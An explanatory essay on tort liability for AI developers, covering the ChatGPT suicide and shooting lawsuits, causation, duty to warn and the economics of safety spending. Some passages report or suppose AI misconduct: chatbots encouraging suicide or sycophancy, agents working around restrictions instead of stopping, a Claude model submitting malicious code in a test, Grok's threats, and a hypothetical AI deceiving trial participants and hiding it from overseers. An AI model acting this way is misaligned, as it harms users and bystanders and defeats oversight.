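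Evidence from other users might help plaintiffs. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co*, Mosk (1974) allowed experts to describe two other accidents in which the same type of gear box had allegedly failed. He reasoned that their testimony was mainly about the similarity of the three gear boxes, which were all made of the same aluminium, and not about the accidents. The families in the coordinated ChatGPT cases may try to use one another's transcripts in the same way. OpenAI would answer that the experts in *Ault* were comparing parts made of the same metal, while each of its users had a different history with the chatbot. This argument has some force, particularly where ChatGPT's memory was on, but it weakens as the number of similar transcripts grows.

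Updates cause a separate problem because the model at issue may be retired before trial. By the time of Soule's trial, a dealer had repaired and resold her Camaro, so the experts had to work from photographs and one broken bracket. A retired model could be just as unavailable unless the developer keeps a copy and lets the plaintiff's experts test it.

Updates also make the usual legal wording hard to apply. The Raines allege that GPT-4o was defective when it left OpenAI's control, but the model runs on OpenAI's own servers, and one of the changes they complain about came nine months after the launch. It would make sense for courts to judge the version that was running when the harm occurred, since the developer, unlike a carmaker, could have changed it the day before without a recall.

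### Fixes made after the injury

If a developer improves its model after a death, the family will want to tell the jury about the change. The type of claim and the court determine whether they can.

Darrell Ault was a passenger in a vehicle called a Scout when it fell 500 feet into a canyon. He blamed its aluminium gear box. The jury heard that the manufacturer had switched to iron three years after the accident, and awarded him $700,000. California bars plaintiffs from using evidence of later repairs to prove negligence or "culpable conduct", because the legislature did not want to discourage repairs. Mosk held that this bar does not apply to strict liability. He thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would delay an improvement, and risk many more injuries and lawsuits, just to keep one jury from hearing about it.

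Justice William Clark dissented, pointing out that carmakers change hundreds of things in every new model, often to save money or increase sales. A jury that hears about only one of those changes may treat it as an admission that the earlier design was defective.

Both arguments are stronger for AI. A developer can fix a model for everyone at once, and each day of delay exposes millions of people to the fault, so holding back an improvement for the sake of one trial would be reckless. Developers also change their models constantly and for many reasons, so an update alone proves very little. A document showing that the developer made the change to correct a particular danger would be much better evidence.

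Whether ChatGPT is a product therefore affects the evidence as well as the legal test. If the judge in the coordinated cases allows the strict liability claims, the families could use OpenAI's measured safety improvements since the suits began as evidence against it. If only negligence is left, they could not use those improvements to prove carelessness, although some courts have admitted later changes to show that an improvement was feasible. *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, part of a legal reference work, explains that since 1997 the federal rules of evidence have excluded later fixes in strict liability cases too. The family in *Lyons*, which is in federal court, could therefore find it harder to use the same updates than the families in state court.

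None of these limits excludes evidence about OpenAI's rule changes of May 2024 and February 2025, because both came before Adam Raine's death.

### Rival models and published tests

A plaintiff can also point to a competitor's safer product, as Soule did when she compared her Camaro with a Ford Mustang. General Motors replied that the Mustang's design did not suit the Camaro and was not clearly safer in every kind of crash. A chatbot developer would reply similarly if a plaintiff compared a general-purpose assistant with a cautious homework tool for children.

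*Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (Kruger, 2018) sets out how such comparisons may be used in California. William Kim lost the use of his arms and legs after his Toyota pickup ran off a mountain road. He argued that the truck should have had electronic stability control as standard, which an expert estimated would have added $300 to $350 to its cost. Toyota pointed out that no manufacturer fitted it as standard to pickups at the time. The court held that a jury may hear what rivals do if this helps it judge feasibility, cost and trade-offs, but that such evidence never decides the case by itself, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a safety feature. The court upheld the jury's verdict for Toyota.

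An AI developer can't win simply by showing that every other chatbot had the same fault. If another company had a better safeguard, that is good evidence that the safeguard was possible, but it isn't enough on its own for a plaintiff to win. The date also matters, because a safeguard that a rival introduced in late 2025 does not prove that OpenAI could have had one that spring.

The developer's own products may offer the best comparison. Kim noted that Toyota already fitted stability control to some of its sport-utility vehicles. The Raines similarly argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT refuse requests for copyrighted material, so it could have done the same for conversations about suicide. The copyright refusals show that OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT refuse. They are weaker evidence that refusing would have been a good idea, because refusing to talk about suicide could harm a user more than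 refusing to provide song lyrics.

Published safety scores can also mislead jurors who aren't told how the tests were run. Justice William Dato made a similar point in a separate opinion in *Kim*, where he compared unexplained evidence about rivals' designs to telling jurors that a product had won a consumer award without telling them how the judges chose the winner. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o on single messages, it scored 100 percent in a category covering self-harm instructions, but it scored 73.5 percent on conversations with several turns. The Raines take these figures from a document that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, and they infer that the company had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single messages.

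The lower score is useful evidence of danger because people use ChatGPT in long conversations, but it does not by itself prove that a safer model was feasible. To prove that, the family would need to show that a model available at about the same time scored better on the same conversations without refusing many more harmless requests. A score for dangerous replies means little without the rate of over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Developers are the most likely to have both figures, and in California a developer that fails to produce them may be unable to meet its burden of proof.

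## What the developer had to foresee, and who caused the harm

A family that proves a defect can still lose, because it also has to connect the defect to the injury. The developer may argue that no reasonable company would have expected such harm, or that someone else, usually the user, caused it. OpenAI has argued both. If courts accept these arguments too readily, developers have little financial reason to prevent the harm, but if courts never accept them, developers may pay for injuries that even a safer model would not have prevented.

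### Expecting a kind of harm

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have anticipated that kind of harm or misuse, even if nobody predicted the exact event. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph* (1983), an allegedly drunk driver left a busy Californian street and hit a man in a telephone booth. The man had seen the car coming but couldn't get out because the door stuck. The California Supreme Court let his case continue because a jury could find that anyone who puts a booth 15 feet from fast traffic should expect a car to hit it eventually. Another car had hit a booth at the same spot less than two years earlier.

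Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly the court describes it. Mathias Habib's family alleges that ChatGPT discussed ancient Greek ideas of the good life with him. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that conversation, but it could more easily have predicted that a chatbot inclined to agree with people would sometimes deepen a vulnerable teenager's despair. A judge who follows *Bigbee* will prefer the broader description.

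Makers must also allow for predictable misuse, such as standing on a chair or driving too fast. Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, in which case the jury should treat it as the sole cause of the harm. Less surprising misuse can still reduce the award. If a jury values a loss at $10 million and puts 30 percent of the fault on the user, the developer owes $7 million.

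### Whether it would have happened anyway

A claimant has to prove factual cause, meaning the harm would not have happened without the defect, and legal cause, meaning the defect and the harm are linked closely enough to hold the developer responsible.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation. In California, the defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. It can be one of several causes, but it does not qualify if the same death would have occurred without it. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a California appeals court applied this rule strictly, holding that a doctor's negligence did not cause a patient's death from cancer if she would probably have died anyway, even if better care would have improved her chances.

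A hypothetical example shows how this rule could work in chatbot cases. Suppose 1,000 severely distressed teenagers use a chatbot. Ten of them would have died by suicide without it, and 15 die with it, so the chatbot caused five of the 15 deaths. If statistics were the only evidence, each family could show only a one-in-three probability that the chatbot caused their child's death. All 15 families would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the five deaths. If 25 teenagers died with the chatbot rather than 15, the probability would be 60 percent and every family could win, including the ten whose children would have died anyway.

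Real families have transcripts, which may show much more about one person than an average can. But a transcript records only what that person told the chatbot, and a jury will also hear about his school, family and medical history.

### When suicide breaks the chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own free act, which broke the chain of legal causation. Someone whose carelessness had contributed to the dead person's misery was therefore not liable for the death.

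One exception covers hospitals and jails, which must take reasonable care of people in their custody who they know are at risk of suicide. Another applies when a defendant's negligence causes the victim to have an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. A California appeals court recognised that second exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), and held that a defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress could be liable even if the victim had no such impulse.

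The families' claims against OpenAI fit these exceptions imperfectly. Nobody claims that the company intended to cause anyone distress. A family may argue that ChatGPT drove a user into a state he could not control, but months of conversation about dying can also suggest that he deliberated. A chatbot company does not have its users in custody. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to hold pastors liable for the suicide of a 24-year-old man they had counselled. OpenAI can argue that it had even less responsibility for its users than the pastors had for him.

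But *Nally* was mainly about a failure to prevent a suicide, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged one. They can also rely on a principle in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the older summary of tort law that Florida follows on product claims. Under that principle, a person's act does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a locksmith who installs a useless lock can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. If ChatGPT's design was dangerous because it might encourage suicidal users, a suicide is the event that a safer design should have made less likely.

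### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said that his full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before first using it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

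OpenAI attributed Adam's death, to the extent that it had any "cause", at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by Radio Royal. Its policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also argued that he should not have used the service without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures, according to Euronews (2025).

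In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this response "disturbing" and said OpenAI was trying "to find fault in everyone else". He was particularly struck that OpenAI accused Adam of breaking its terms and conditions. The family's complaint had called the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The Raines also counted 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide, about six times the number of mentions by Adam that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged.

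The terms-of-use argument is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. A company usually bans something because it expects people to try it, so the ban on discussing self-harm is evidence that OpenAI foresaw such conversations. Likewise, the rule about parental consent is evidence that it foresaw minors signing up without consent. OpenAI may still ask a jury to assign Adam some of the fault for getting around safeguards, but a jury may be reluctant to blame a suicidal 16-year-old for breaking a contract.

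His earlier suicidal thoughts are a more serious problem for the family. Courts do not excuse a defendant merely because the victim was unusually fragile, and OpenAI knew that some of its users would be. But the thoughts matter to factual cause, because they make it more plausible that he would have died even without ChatGPT. The family's best answer would be evidence that his condition worsened or his plans became more definite as he used it.

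ChatGPT's directions to seek help could support either side. They may show that the safeguard worked and that Adam rejected it. They also show that the system detected his danger more than 100 times, which makes it hard to call the danger unforeseeable. A jury would need to see what ChatGPT wrote between those directions, because recommending a crisis line does little to protect a user if the model then returns to the plan.

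### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

OpenAI's foreseeability argument is stronger when a user attacks somebody else. The company argues that it could not have known the Florida State University gunman's plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360. In ABC News' *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*, a spokesman said that ChatGPT had not encouraged the crime and had given factual answers available from many public sources. This is partly an argument about factual cause, because a gunman who could have found the same facts with a search engine may not have needed ChatGPT.

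Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the shooting, answers that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. She will need examples from before April 2025, since later attacks cannot show what OpenAI should have expected then. She also alleges in her complaint that ChatGPT "should have realized" where the gunman's questions, taken together, were leading, according to LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Under that theory, she would not need to show that an employee read the conversations. But courts have not settled whether a company knows whatever its model could have inferred. Her argument is stronger as a design claim that OpenAI should have trained the model to consider a user's questions together.

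People generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but the California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists in 1976. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, recounts that a psychiatric outpatient told his doctors at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors notified the campus police, who released him after he promised to stay away from her, and he later killed her. The court held that therapists who recognise, or ought to recognise, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect any victim they could reasonably identify. Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty, 17 that permit therapists to warn, and four with neither.

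### Whether a flagged conversation counts as knowledge

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the hardest test of whether a similar duty applies to AI companies. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old woman killed eight people and then herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, but she opened another, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Families suing OpenAI say it had flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

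OpenAI staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided against it because, as Lior explains, its threshold required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm. British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to report her, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Sam Altman later wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police.

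OpenAI denies that it had a legal duty to warn the police. In a motion that became public on 7 December 2026, it argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a therapist has when a patient threatens "a readily identifiable person", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It had filed the motion weeks earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). In September OpenAI had also asked to move the cases to British Columbia, so a Californian judge may never decide whether it had a duty to warn.

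Lior favours a narrow duty covering conversations that automated systems flag as dangerous. She considers the Tumbler Ridge case relatively straightforward because people at OpenAI reviewed the flagged material. She also thinks a company can disclose a threat more easily than a therapist can, because its confidentiality duties are weaker. OpenAI argued that a federal privacy law, the Stored Communications Act, prevented the release of the chat logs in court, but the judge found it had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

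An automated flag is much weaker evidence than a reviewer's judgment. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 will commit serious violence, and a classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will produce about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 will be dangerous. A duty to report every flag would send the police to thousands of harmless people, such as novelists and angry teenagers. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a suicide case, Google allegedly ignored 38 flags on one man's account in five weeks, but the label was only "sensitive content". A flag for planning gun violence that alarmed trained staff is far more specific.

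Lior is therefore probably right that human review creates knowledge of a danger. But the *Tarasoff* duty also requires an identifiable victim, which review does not provide. A court would have to extend the duty to cover a threat against nobody in particular.

A stalking victim suing OpenAI relies on negligent entrustment, the theory used against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. She argues that the company must take care in deciding whether to "provide, restore, or continue access" for users who pose a foreseeable danger to others, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A company could meet that duty by closing a user's account, without knowing whom the user might attack. But closing the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT.

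Even if OpenAI had no duty to warn, it could still face a claim that ChatGPT itself helped an attacker, because that claim concerns what the company's product did. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge attacker's requests over 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It also says that she complained about the newer, more cautious versions, announced that she would use another company's model, and then used ChatGPT over 90 percent less. If that is right, it weakens the causal link to OpenAI, and it means that one developer's safety training may send a dangerous user to a less careful rival.

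Unlike a duty to warn, liability for what the model wrote would give OpenAI a direct reason to train it differently.

### Actions nobody requested

AI agents can harm people who never used them, even when no user meant any harm. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. The user didn't request the copying, the developer didn't plan it, and the agent can't be sued because it is not a legal person. They argue that an agent's autonomy therefore obscures the foreseeability and intent that a claim against the user or developer depends on.

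*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) compares the company using an agent to an employer. An employer can be liable for hiring someone without proper checks or for failing to supervise them. It can also be vicariously liable, meaning it answers for an employee's wrongdoing at work even if it was careful. The comparison fits the business that deploys an agent better than it fits the developer, which may not know what tasks its customers assign. Gabison and Xian also observe that users may be unable to spot or repair a flaw in the model, which is a reason to put the cost on the developer.

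An early example of unwanted behaviour came from xAI's Grok, a chatbot rather than an agent. In July 2025 it began posting antisemitic messages and, when users prompted it, wrote violent threats about the commentator Will Stancil. Butler's *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* argues that the *Garcia* order could support holding the company liable in such cases, and that the threat of a product suit might make developers add safeguards in advance. xAI could not easily have called the posts unforeseeable, because users had provoked Microsoft's Tay into something similar years earlier.

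Developers' own reports now make the same point about agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. The institute says no harm resulted.

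After these disclosures, a developer cannot credibly claim that it was unforeseeable that an agent would get around a restriction. The developer does not need to understand why agents do this, just as the phone company did not need to know why a particular driver would leave the road. The same applies to rival developers, because a reasonable developer reads what others in its field publish. The prospect of liability may discourage companies from testing and publishing, but that is a separate problem.

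A report from October 2026 cannot prove what a developer should have expected in June, although the developer's internal records might. A developer may also argue that a test was unlike ordinary use. The UK institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and given the model internet access, so the institute might have shared the blame if someone had been hurt.

Causation is often simpler with agents than with chatbots. If an agent deletes a stranger's files, no troubled person's decision comes between the model's output and the damage. The stranger also never accepted any terms of use. California has allowed injured bystanders to bring strict liability claims since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a case about a car that swerved into another after its drive shaft apparently failed. But product liability generally covers injury to people and their property, not purely financial loss.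 A business that spends a week investigating an agent's intrusion may therefore have no product liability claim, even if the intrusion was foreseeable.

### Failures nobody has seen before

Foreseeability is least useful for a new kind of failure. Lawyers can always describe an event so broadly that it seems predictable. "The agent did something harmful" would cover every case, but it wouldn't tell a developer which precautions to take. "The agent got past an access control" is specific enough to act on. If no earlier test or incident matches the injury at that level of detail, the result depends on the type of claim.

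| Claim | What the developer had to be able to foresee | Likely result for a wholly new failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | This kind of harm | Fails |
| Failure to warn (California) | A risk that experts knew of or could have discovered | Usually fails |
| Design defect, Restatement (Third) | A risk that a safer design would have reduced | Fails |
| Design defect (California) | The way people would use the product | May succeed, as the jury can use hindsight |

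The last row applies only if a court treats the agent as a product. A California jury could then find the design defective because of a danger nobody recognised when the developer released the agent. The developer could not have known which behaviour to train away, so the risk of such a verdict would mainly encourage precautions that work against many failures, such as giving agents less access and requiring a person's approval before irreversible actions.

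## What economic theory says liability does to spending on safety

A developer that expects to lose lawsuits will spend more on safety only while the extra spending saves it money. Economists use a simple model to find where it will stop. Write x for what the developer spends on safety, H(x) for the harm it should still expect to cause at that level of spending, and q for the share of that harm it ends up paying for. The developer chooses x to make this sum as small as possible:

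x + q·H(x)

Society bears all of the harm, whoever pays for it, so society's best choice minimises x + H(x). The table gives an invented example for a developer under strict liability, in $ millions a year.

| Spending on safety | Expected harm | Cost to society, and to the developer if q = 1 | Cost to the developer if q = 0.5 | Cost to the developer if q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | **20** |
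| 10 | 60 | 70 | **40** | 22 |
| 25 | 35 | **60** | 42.5 | 32 |
| 60 | 25 | 85 | 72.5 | 65 |

Society does best if the developer spends $25 million. The first $10 million removes $40 million of harm and the next $15 million removes $25 million, but another $35 million would remove only $10 million. Returns on safety training probably diminish like this. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that the cost of accidents falls as b/n^β, where n is the amount of safety training data, b is the size of the problem and β is how easily the model learns. If β is 0.5, halving the cost takes four times as much data.

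A developer that pays for all the harm also picks $25 million. If it pays for half, it stops at $10 million, because the next $15 million would save it only $12.5 million in damages. If it pays for a fifth, it spends nothing.

Suppose the first $10 million of safety spending buys a classifier and an age check, and the next $15 million pays for retraining the model. A developer that pays for half the harm will buy the classifier and age check but not the retraining. Weak liability would make the service somewhat safer, but the developer wouldn't invest in alignment.

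### When the developer pays for only part of the harm

Many things could keep q below 1. For example, some victims never sue, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices.

A negligence rule is less vulnerable to this problem. Suppose courts treat $25 million as reasonable care, so that a developer spending that much owes nothing for the $35 million of harm that remains. If q is 0.5, the developer can spend nothing and expect to pay $50 million in damages, spend $10 million at a total expected cost of $40 million, or spend $25 million and pay no damages. It chooses to spend $25 million because that is the cheapest option. Raising spending from $10 million to $25 million saves the developer $30 million in expected damages, compared with $12.5 million under strict liability, because meeting the standard of care removes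 its remaining liability.

The rule still fails if q is low enough. If q is 0.2, spending nothing costs the developer $20 million, which is less than the $25 million it would cost to be careful. With these numbers, a developer that pays for less than a quarter of the harm spends nothing under either rule.

Design defect claims decided by the risk-utility test have the same weakness as the negligence rule, because the court has to know what the right design was. If jurors can judge only the classifier and the age check, the standard in practice is $10 million of spending. The developer will spend that much, pay no damages, and leave $60 million of harm. Strict liability doesn't require the court to work out the best level of spending, but it works only if q is close to 1.

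Courts could correct for a low q by multiplying damages by 1/q. If only a fifth of the harm leads to payment, for example, each successful plaintiff would receive five times their loss. The developer's expected bill is then q × (1/q) × H(x) = H(x), so it picks $25 million again. But nobody knows q, and it probably varies from one kind of harm to another.

A developer can also lower q through its own choices. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability discourages companies from investigating their own products, because each test may produce evidence for a plaintiff. Suppose our developer spends $10 million on safety, which leaves $60 million of harm, and pays for half of that harm. A $2 million testing programme would cut the harm to $50 million, but its records would help plaintiffs and raise q to 0.7. Society would gain $8 million from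 the testing, but the developer's bill for damages and testing would rise from $30 million to $37 million, so it has a financial reason not to test.

How a company releases a model matters in the same way. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs of what people do with it. If the developer instead publishes the weights (the numbers that define the model), anyone can run a private copy, and the victims of a cyberattack will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, notes that requiring victims to prove causation can therefore reward the riskier kind of release. He thinks strict liability makes this worse, because under negligence a jury could at least hold the choice of release against the developer.

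### Care, and the amount of activity

The economist Steven Shavell is known for an argument for strict liability that does not depend on q. Negligence controls how carefully people do something, but usually not how much they do it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the shops because it is prettier. He drives carefully, so no court would call him negligent, but every extra mile puts pedestrians at risk. If he had to pay for any injury he caused, he would take the long route only when the view was worth the added risk.

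A chatbot developer makes choices like this when it decides how many people to serve and how long to keep them talking. Suppose it is already careful, and doubling its users would earn it $20 million after safety costs but add $35 million of harm. It would expand under negligence, because careful developers don't pay for the harm they cause, but not under strict liability with q at 1, because it would owe the full $35 million.

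Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, applies the argument to advanced AI. As Ramakrishnan recounts it, Weil says that negligence law doesn't help when a model fails in a way that no known precaution would have prevented, since a court can't name the step the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. Courts already accept that a drug company may be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers, including OpenAI in *Raine*, say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

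Ramakrishnan is probably right about a model that was obviously dangerous at release. But Shavell's point still applies to decisions that no jury would call careless, such as offering a reasonably safe chatbot to another ten million people.

Strict liability has a drawback of its own when a product benefits people who don't pay for it. Suppose a user asks for code that is almost certainly for honest work but could be misused. If the developer must pay for any misuse, it will refuse too many requests like this, because it bears the risk and receives almost none of the benefit. Shavell and Weil would both use subsidies to deal with outside benefits. But Ramakrishnan observes that a general subsidy for AI development would leave the developer with just as much reason to refuse that request, and a subsidy for each useful answer would be almost impossible to run.

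This objection is much weaker when a model encourages a suicide, because nobody benefits from that behaviour. Ramakrishnan would let the plaintiff in such a case reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness, but would still let the developer argue that it took reasonable care. This would raise q without removing the reward for care.

### Whether the market already does the work

The model so far assumes that a developer would spend nothing on safety if nobody could sue it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, dispute that assumption. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 percent after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. It recovered to 24 percent after the maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons. A company that fears such a collapse in sales will take precautions even if nobody can sue it, and many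 products must also meet safety regulations. So the benefit of liability is only the safety it adds beyond what market pressure and regulation already produce.

Product liability is also expensive. On average, victims and companies together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. Polinsky and Shavell add that many victims already have insurance, and that legal costs raise prices, which discourages people from buying useful products. They conclude that the case for product liability is weak for widely sold goods, whose problems attract journalists and regulators.

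The figures in the table show that whether liability is worth having depends on how much the developer would spend on safety without it. Suppose the fear of losing customers already makes the developer spend $10 million, for a total cost to society of $70 million. Full strict liability would raise its spending to $25 million and cut that total to $60 million before legal costs. But if every victim sued and won, paying out $35 million in damages would add at least $35 million in legal costs. The total would then be at least $95 million, so society would be better off without the lawsuits. If the market had no effect, the total without liability would be $100 million, and liability would be just about worth having at the minimum legal costs.

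In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) answer that Polinsky and Shavell's evidence, mostly anecdotes about falling sales and a few inconclusive studies, is far too thin to justify abolishing ordinary negligence claims against manufacturers along with strict liability. They also find Polinsky and Shavell's trust in markets and regulators inexplicable. Their main objection is that people should be able to hold a company to account when it wrongfully injures them. Polinsky and Shavell deliberately left fairness out of their calculation, so they can't rebut this objection with their figures. But the objection is a reason to let families sue, not evidence that their lawsuits make products safer.

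Chatbots fit the uneasy case in that they are very widely used and the press reports the deaths. They fit it less well in other ways. Polinsky and Shavell accept that market pressure is weak when a harm is rare, hard to trace to the product or slow to appear, and a delusion that grows over months of conversation may be all three. Customers may even reward a defect. Users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update, for example, liked it. Markets also respond to people's beliefs about a product, even if they may be wrong. Audi's sales fell by 69 percent after reports of its cars accelerating suddenly, although the cars may have had no mechanical fault.

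Safety regulation of the most advanced models is also still weak, so the argument that regulation makes liability less necessary doesn't apply to them either. Some of the people who sue over chatbots were never customers. Polinsky and Shavell say that liability is easier to justify when a company injures strangers, because strangers can't punish it by shopping elsewhere. By that reasoning, the estate of a woman killed by a ChatGPT user has a stronger economic case than the user's own estate.

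Lawsuits can also strengthen the market's response. Customers can react only to dangers they know about, and they may learn more from a complaint that quotes a company's internal messages than from any product review. A developer might therefore respond to the publicity from a case even if it expects to win.

### Disasters larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes, and the part it can't pay doesn't deter it. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But a developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million a year. It would turn down a safeguard that cost $700 million a year and removed the risk entirely, although society would gain $300 million a year from it.

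If the possible harm grew to $5 trillion, the developer's expected loss would still be $500 million. As Weil explained in Noema, a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets. Multiplying the damages doesn't help, because the company couldn't pay even the original award.

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains to developers and policymakers how existing law might treat large-scale harm. In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence deals with such harm better than strict liability, and gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The first three columns below are his, and the other two follow from them. Dollar amounts are in millions.

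| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm to society | Cost plus expected loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | **60** |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | **400** | 205 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, although society would much prefer the comprehensive one. If a court would treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can avoid liability by adopting it at a cost of $50 million. That is less than the $60 million it would otherwise pay, so it upgrades. This supports Ramakrishnan's argument.

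But Learned Hand's formula for negligence would require the comprehensive regime rather than the advanced one, because the extra $150 million removes $800 million of expected harm. If courts insist on that standard, complying costs $200 million, so the developer goes back to the basic regime and risks ruin. The correct standard therefore produces less safety than the less demanding one. A negligence rule reduces the problem without solving it, and Ramakrishnan agrees that liability alone cannot make developers careful enough about harms of this size.

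Financial distress could make matters worse. A developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for may have years before a court rules against it. Until then it has little left to lose, and a rational owner might gamble on rushing out a more powerful model that could earn enough to save the company.

### Damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes a solution to the judgment-proof problem. Since no court can collect damages after a catastrophe, he would make the developer pay punitive damages earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have been much worse.

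He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury also finds that deploying a system like this carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Punitive damages would divide that $2 billion among the participants, giving each $20 million on top of compensation for their own harm.

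This arithmetic holds only if the near miss is certain to happen and to reach court. If the chance of that was one in ten when the developer decided to deploy the system, it would have expected to pay $200 million, a tenth of the risk it was creating. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to equal that risk.

Existing law also limits the punitive damages Weil proposes. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they rarely allow awards that are a large multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example the multiple is 200. He thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but would prefer legislation, because developers need to know about the liability before they decide what to build. He would combine the punitive damages with strict liability and with compulsory insurance, in amounts that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.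 A developer that couldn't get insurance or raise enough capital from investors couldn't deploy the model.

Weil defends asking a jury to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen, arguing that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some such estimate and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing a particular system fail. This is a fair answer to people who favour regulation, but it is less reassuring to a defendant, because a regulator that overestimates the risk can revise its rule, while a $2 billion award is hard to undo.

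Weil's proposal also requires an injured person. The malicious code that a Claude model submitted in the UK AI Security Institute's test was a near miss in the ordinary sense, but it apparently gave nobody an injury to sue over, so the developer would have paid nothing under the proposal.

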